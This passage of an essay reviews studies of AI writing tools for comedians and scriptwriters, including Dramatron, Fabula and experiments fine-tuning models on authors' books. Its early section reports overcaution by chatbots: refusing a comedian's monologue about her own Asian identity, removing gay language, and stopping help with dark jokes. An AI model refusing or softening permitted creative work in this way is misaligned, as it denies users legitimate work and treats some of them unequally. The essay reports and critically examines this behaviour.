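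This is a matter of authorship as well as taste. Performers on stage with Improbotics and writers using Dramatron exercise much of their control by choosing from what the model offers. A comedian cannot choose a line that the model's developer has trained it not to write. She can at least tell from an outright refusal that something is missing. Softened text is worse in this respect, because she may take it for the model's best attempt and never learn that the developer influenced it.

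The most striking complaints were about identity. One participant asked the chatbot for a comic monologue about Asian women, from her own point of view, and got a statement about fostering "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another noticed that it would write one for a white man. A third found that it removed the gay language from their material, and a fourth had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist". Participants regarded this as a form of censorship.

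That is a strong word for it, since all of them could still write the material themselves and perform it. The charge of unequal treatment is harder to answer. A writing tool that works for a white man and fails for an Asian woman is a worse tool for her, whatever the company intended. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few individual requests, and a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Running the two monologue requests fifty times each would have shown whether the difference was systematic.

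Lighter moderation would not have fixed everything. When one comedian switched the conversation to Indian languages, the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. The training text is a more likely cause than moderation, and several participants thought it included too little from their part of the world.

Another comedian, whose material is often dark, said that the chatbot stopped helping because it seemed to interpret the jokes as a sign of suicidal thoughts. It was wrong about this user, but people in real danger also send such messages to public chatbots, which may have only the words to tell them apart. One participant wanted performers to set the filters themselves. That is reasonable for a tool sold to comedians but much riskier for one that anyone can use.

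### Whose values, and whose data

Mirowski and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the way companies train chatbots for everyone at once. People rate the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The ratings don't reflect who will perform a line or who will hear it, so a slur that a gay comedian uses about himself in a club may look the same as one that a stranger shouts in the street.

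The researchers mainly propose aligning models with particular communities. Comedians and their audiences would agree on values and acceptable language, then train or adapt a model on their own work and feedback. The researchers also want models to take in more context, such as the speaker, the audience and the purpose of the text, and they want artists to decide how to moderate the output. They want comedians to control how training data is gathered and selected, and to know where it came from. They offer no technical design for handling context and leave the "thorny open questions" to the reader.

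Control of the data is the hardest of these to achieve. An hour of stand-up is perhaps 9,000 words, so a thousand comedians who each gave an hour would supply about nine million. General language models learn from hundreds of billions of words or more. A comedians' model would therefore almost certainly be an existing model with some further training, which the researchers describe as readily available. The members could control what they added, but they would have no say over the model's original training text, which most of the objections about consent concern.

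A community also has to decide whose taste counts. The participants disagreed about whether a model should imitate a Black comedian, and a majority of comedians could overrule a minority, much as a company's raters do now. Mirowski and colleagues recognise that relying on a small group to prevent harm is risky. They suggest ways of holding communities to account, and assume that comedians do not want to harm or lose their audience. They exclude comedy that spreads hateful stereotypes from their argument because they count it as hate speech. But somebody still has to decide which jokes spread hateful stereotypes, and companies now make that decision badly.

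The researchers raise a deeper objection to their own proposal. Comedians can use offensive language because they answer to an audience for it and can claim to belong to the group they are joking about, but a model can do neither. People might not accept a reclaimed slur from a model even if it handled context perfectly and spoke just like a member of the group.

The objection is strongest when a model performs by itself. If a comedian picks the line and says it on stage, she supplies the membership and accountability that the model lacks, because she belongs to the group and faces the audience. One participant took this view and said that responsibility for the material "is on me". This is a good argument for Mirowski's preference for tools over replacements. It fails if an outsider uses a community's model to borrow that community's voice, and the model can't reliably detect whether the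 user is an outsider.

### Credit and paid work

American screenwriters were on strike during the Edinburgh workshop, and participants brought up their fears about AI. Mirowski and colleagues cite the agreement that the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won in 2023. Under it, AI could not write or rewrite "literary material", which includes scripts, and AI-generated text did not count as source material.

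The second rule matters because a writer who adapts source material, such as a novel, may have a weaker claim to credit and to later rights in the script. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who generates a rough draft with a tool like Dramatron and hires a writer to turn it into a usable screenplay can't treat her as the adapter of a machine-generated story.

They protected a writer's credit once a producer had hired her, but did not oblige the producer to hire as many writers as before. They also depended on a union and an employer. A stand-up who writes her own show and sells her own tickets has no producer to bargain with over AI, and the pressure she feels may come from her colleagues. One participant said friends had stopped speaking to them because of their AI show. Another had a friend who was deeply upset about the use of generative AI in a flyer.

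## Fabula and writers' concerns about control, skills and jobs

The comedians in 2023 could criticise the chatbots but not change them. With Fabula, an app for writing scripts and stories, Mirowski and his team at Google DeepMind tried participatory design, which means developing a tool together with its intended users. *Building a Narrative Storytelling Sidekick with the Writers' Community* (Mirowski, Wedin, Amplayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the app, the writers' objections and the team's changes. Fabula runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, and writers can request access.

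### Plan, scenes and script

Fabula plans a story before writing it, as Dramatron did, but its plan is far more detailed and stays connected to the script. The story plan lists the scenes and gives each one a place, a time, a social situation and a summary of events, along with what the audience should learn and feel. A scene plan then divides each scene into beats, passages of up to about ten lines in which something dramatically significant happens. The script contains the lines themselves. A writer can edit either plan or the script by hand, or type an instruction such as "X vanishes in scene 4".

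The plan also covers the characters. The language model proposes an "existential question" for the story, such as whether success matters more than authenticity, and sets out what each character shows the world and what they hide. In every scene, it gives the important characters an objective, an obstacle and something to lose.

Suppose Agnes, the lighthouse keeper, hides the key to the lamp room until the last scene. If the writer changes the plan so that Tom finds it in scene two, Fabula can rewrite the later scenes to match. If the writer instead adds a line to the script in which Agnes hands Tom the key, Fabula adjusts the plan, unless the writer has switched that function off. In Dramatron, writers had to make such updates themselves.

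The more advanced versions of Fabula also make choices that the writer never sees. They generate several candidates for a plan or a scene, have the model list the strengths and weaknesses of each, and keep the one it rates highest. To reduce clichés and plagiarism, Fabula first has the model name well-known stories to avoid. This should help prevent copying from famous works such as "Star Wars", but the list is unlikely to include an obscure play.

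### Surprise and control

The novelist George R. R. Martin divides writers into architects, who plan everything in advance, and gardeners, who plant a seed and find out what grows. Fabula has a view for each. The architect view shows the plan beside the script. The gardener view hides the plan while the writer develops the story one beat at a time, but the model still follows it.

Mirowski told Barale in an interview that in about 2024 his colleague Richard Evans showed him a prototype called Dramabox, and a language model's output surprised him for the first time in a couple of years. The program had made a plan, which it followed and revised as he typed. He saw only the text, which "created an illusion of agency", and the characters seemed to be pursuing aims of their own. He thinks many AI tools seem autonomous for the same reason. In the architect view, the writer loses both the illusion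 and the surprise, but can change the relationships or the source of suspense individually.

Mirowski wants writers to have both. He compares the gardener view to improvising with a robot, where actors accept a strange line and see where it leads. An improviser can redirect the scene, but writers told the team that the gardener view sometimes kept going in its own direction because of a plan they could not see. Mirowski told Barale that he hoped to learn whether users felt the story was "constantly fighting them". He had not used this view much, partly because the writers he worked with wanted to rework existing material and were happy to see its structure.

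Writers also had incomplete control in the architect view. One performer could not add a character without upsetting the rest of the plot. A playwright changed scene three so that a character ended up in prison, but found the same character free in scene six. In response, the team added locks that protect chosen parts of the story, buttons for adding and deleting scenes, and a chat window. In follow-up sessions, two participants praised the added flexibility. Working upwards from the script remained harder than working down from the plan, and the team left this problem for later.

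Experienced writers also wanted a kind of surprise that hiding the plan cannot provide. Two asked for an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs. Fabula's developers had been improving its stories with an automatic rater, a language model that scores a script against 63 guidelines, most of them from books on storytelling. Its preferences correlated well with those of human judges (0.83). But one guideline requires a clear climax and another requires no inconsistencies, so a story may be quite conventional even if it surprises a gardener who hasn't seen the plan. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues concede that such a rater may remove the oddities that experienced writers build on.

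### Starting from a draft

Mirowski calls the method behind Fabula convergent iteration. The writer gives the program an idea and gradually reshapes the draft it returns, rather than starting from a blank page. The team describes this as a shift from "creating" a story to "finding" one, and compares it to searching Borges's imaginary library of all possible books.

In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, Kreminski (2024) describes writing as a series of decisions. A 1,500-word text takes at least roughly 1,500 of them, because the author has to choose each word as well as the plot and tone. In the past, hardly anyone could write a longer text without making more decisions. Now a writer can type one sentence and get a whole story, leaving most of the decisions to the model. The writer's intention is then spread thinly across the text, which Kreminski calls the "dearth of the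 author". This would help explain why people often feel little ownership of such text, and why different users of one tool write similar stories.

Counting decisions ignores that some matter more than others. Making Tom the son of Agnes shapes the play more than a hundred choices of adjective, and film directors do much of their work by choosing among takes. But a writer who shapes only the plot has a strong claim to the plot, not to the dialogue. Kreminski also grants that some people put a great deal of intention into AI work by rejecting dozens of versions before they accept one. The objection applies mainly to users who accept whatever the AI produces.

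Fabula's detailed plan could even increase the number of decisions a writer makes. Kreminski hopes for tools that produce an "abundance of the author" by drawing out intentions the writer has not yet expressed, and argues that questions, outlines and critiques leave more to the writer than finished prose does. "What is Agnes hiding?" is a good question of this kind. In convergent iteration, however, the model usually answers it first, and the writer then decides whether to object. Leaving the answer blank until the writer has tried to fill it in would meet Kreminski's objection better, but it would also bring back some of the difficulty of starting from a blank page.

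### What writers said about the tool

Eighteen experts gave one-hour interviews about the design, and 25 attended three-hour sessions in which they tried Fabula, filled in a questionnaire and joined a focus group. One person did both, making 42 participants. The team recruited them through personal contacts and contacts of contacts, and paid them. Hundreds of colleagues and more than 250 outside writers also tested the app. The testers were largely positive about recommending it and its effect on their desire to write, but they had volunteered, and many were novices or amateurs.

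The 25 session writers had mixed feelings about ownership, pride and the uniqueness of their text. Self-described novices and people who had worked in film gave the highest scores on the Creativity Support Index, the 100-point questionnaire the comedians had also answered, and theatre makers gave the lowest. Splitting 25 people by field leaves very small groups, so this ranking is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because writers who asked for a stage play found that Fabula kept returning to screenplay format. A Polish playwright also objected that planning what an audience should feel is the opposite of theatre that invites many interpretations.

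Writers valued Fabula's help with structure and early ideas more than its dialogue. A playwright and performer said it was "not great at dialogue" but "really good at setting scenes", and would use it only at the very beginning of a project. The same person liked its one-liner for a drag queen so much that they planned to steal it. The Polish playwright found that reading the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. A television producer questioned the need for help with a blank page and recommended going for a walk without a phone.

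The writers disagreed about authorship. Two felt the work was theirs because they had edited it heavily, while others said most of it came from the AI or that it lacked an author's voice. A rapper found much of the output inspiring, and put this down to having "top-loaded it so much" with their own material. That fits Kreminski's account, in which ownership grows with the share of decisions a person makes. But the rapper also wondered whether a thousand other people might get the same story from similar prompts. Another writer rejected writing as riffing on knowledge "outside of you and not inside of you". Better editing controls would not satisfy that writer, who objected to treating writing as a search at all.

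### Losing skills, or never learning them

Novices gave Fabula high scores, but they are also most at risk of deskilling. Kreminski expects them to defer to the machine more than experienced writers do, because they have not yet learned to recognise cliché. Several participants had the same fear. One said that some writing skills improve only "by doing it", and a comedian was glad that the tool had not existed in their childhood because they would have relied on it too much. A high support score shows that people enjoyed the tool and thought the results worth the effort, but not whether they could write a better scene without it.

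The team responded by moving towards feedback and teaching. Writers can now upload their own script, and a chatbot analyses it and suggests improvements. The writers studied in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) were less interested in receiving good AI text than in learning to write better from a tool's feedback, which supports this change. ARU's workshop announcement, *Tinkering with a narratology sidekick for storytelling with the writers’ community*, advertises ideation, feedback and interactive storytelling as uses.

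Feedback leaves the writing to the learner only if she does the rewriting, but in Fabula she can pass the chatbot's criticism straight back to the generator and have it rewrite the scene. The chatbot also draws on the automatic rater's guidelines, so it may teach students to write stories that fit those guidelines. A playwright who took part suggested that teachers should be able to hide parts of the tool, such as the characters' psychology, so that students work these out for themselves. Others thought students should choose what to hide. Letting teachers decide seems better for beginners, who cannot easily tell which kinds of help will hold them back.

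Some uses avoid the problem because students are practising a different skill. Mirowski told Barale about a workshop at the National Youth Theatre in London, where young adults used Fabula to make alternative versions of *Romeo and Juliet*, for instance by swapping the characters' genders, and then performed them. The students were exploring the play as actors, so it mattered less that a machine had written the variations. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues also worry that early-career writers who get feedback from a program will miss out on each other's, and they suggest using Fabula in small groups.

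### What an employer can do with it

Some writers saw a tool for producing scripts cheaply and in bulk. One playwright thought the set-up suited "mass produced scripts" and criticised an industry that wants writing but not a writer. The playwright who admired its scene-setting called it "absolutely amazing" for anyone who wants "mediocre, sloppy content without having to pay". A screenwriter said, as praise, that they would have been pretty happy with such a first draft from a human, but a producer might take that as a reason not to commission a human writer.

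None of the team's changes prevents a studio from reworking a writer's script without her. Playwrights can upload scripts to rework their own material, but a studio can use the same feature. An American producer in the study said that quick adjustments to existing scripts are essential in television, and a Dutch television executive wanted to change a character and see the consequences for other series. Writers sometimes do such work for a fee. Locking a scene stops the software from changing it, but an employer who can unlock the scene can still have it rewritten. Whether the employer has to bring the writer back for revisions depends on her contract and on agreements such as the one American screenwriters won in 2023.

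### The limits of participation

The team promised testers that they would keep ownership of their stories, including any text they made with Fabula. The team would not publish their material without written permission and did not train any model on their data.

These promises cover what writers put into Fabula but not the works used to train Gemini. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues report complaints that the training data neglects feminist, queer and non-Western storytelling, but they do not discuss whether the people who wrote the training text consented to its use. Their focus-group questions included one about copyright, though they report no answers to it. The older objection from the comedians' workshops therefore still applies, even if a writer fully owns her new story.

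The team warns against "participation washing", a term from Mona Sloane and colleagues that it applies to projects that use people's feedback merely to improve a product, without letting them negotiate the values behind it. The team says it used Fabula to bring conflicts into the open, even those it could not resolve, and it does print harsh criticism of its own work. Writers also got many of the changes they asked for.

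Nearly all those changes were to the app, but some of the most serious complaints were about Gemini. It made characters white and middle-class when writers hadn't specified their race or class. When a comedian asked for a Muslim character, the model supplied only a generic Muslim name. The team admits that changing the "entire underlying structure" of such a model is often infeasible. Participants could influence the buttons and the planning questions, but not the model's training or who would use the tool. The team is candid, so "washing" is too harsh a word, but these writers had much less power than "participatory design" suggests.

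### Competing with a model trained on one's books

Participants found Gemini poor at imitating Brecht, Pinter and other playwrights, though further training can improve this. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) report on a contest between language models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both papers use the same writers and basic experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

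The writers and three models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Each received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. Judges then compared a human and an AI version without knowing which was which, and the writers served as expert judges of each other's work. When the models were only prompted, most of the experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs.

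The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, separately for each author. They cut the books into short passages, had a model summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. The experts now preferred the AI passage for quality in 62.2% of pairs.

Chakrabarty and colleagues added 516 college-educated general readers and analysed individual judgements. They estimate that the fine-tuned AI would win on quality 58% of the time with experts and 70% with general readers. For closeness to the author's style, the figures are 74% and 80%. They give most results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their ratio of 8.16 for experts on style compares the odds of choosing the AI with the odds of choosing the human:

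(0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.26 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 8.1

It therefore describes a model that wins about three comparisons in four, not eight in nine.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 these writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which would take a good deal of human work to turn into a novel. The passages were also short, and the writers were imitating someone else, which they may not do especially well. Nobody compared the AI with Margaret Atwood herself. Because the judging was blind, the experiment cannot show whether readers would buy a book they knew a machine had written.

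In later interviews, 21 of the writers learned how they and their colleagues had voted. One called AI a threat to a writer's ability to turn "their craft into a livelihood", while another thought readers would still want a named author. For each interview, the researchers gave the writer 15 pairs in which the AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own work, so some distress was to be expected.

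Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues call the 2025 experiment thought-provoking. They reply in a footnote that writers arguably see imitating a style as contrived, since they mainly want to find their own voice and tell their own stories. They cite *Copying style, Extracting value* (Porquet, Wang and Chilton, 2024), a study of four illustrators and no writers. The researchers fine-tuned an image model on the illustrators' work and had them try it. The illustrators recognised their colours and textures but not their style, and none feared replacement.

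Porquet and colleagues reach a less comforting conclusion than the one in the footnote. The illustrators rated copies of each other's work more highly than copies of their own, so a copy that disappoints the artist may satisfy someone else, possibly including clients with small budgets and tight deadlines. The researchers argue that such models help these clients extract value from an artist's style without involving the artist.

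The footnote fairly answers what writers want from a tool, but it does not address what other people will pay for, which writers' income depends on. A novelist with loyal readers may be safe for a long time, because those readers want her next book and not a good imitation. But imitation is a normal part of some writing jobs. A long-running television series needs staff who can write in a voice that someone else created, and a model fine-tuned on the old episodes would compete for that work. Television screenwriters are among the people Fabula's team set out to support.
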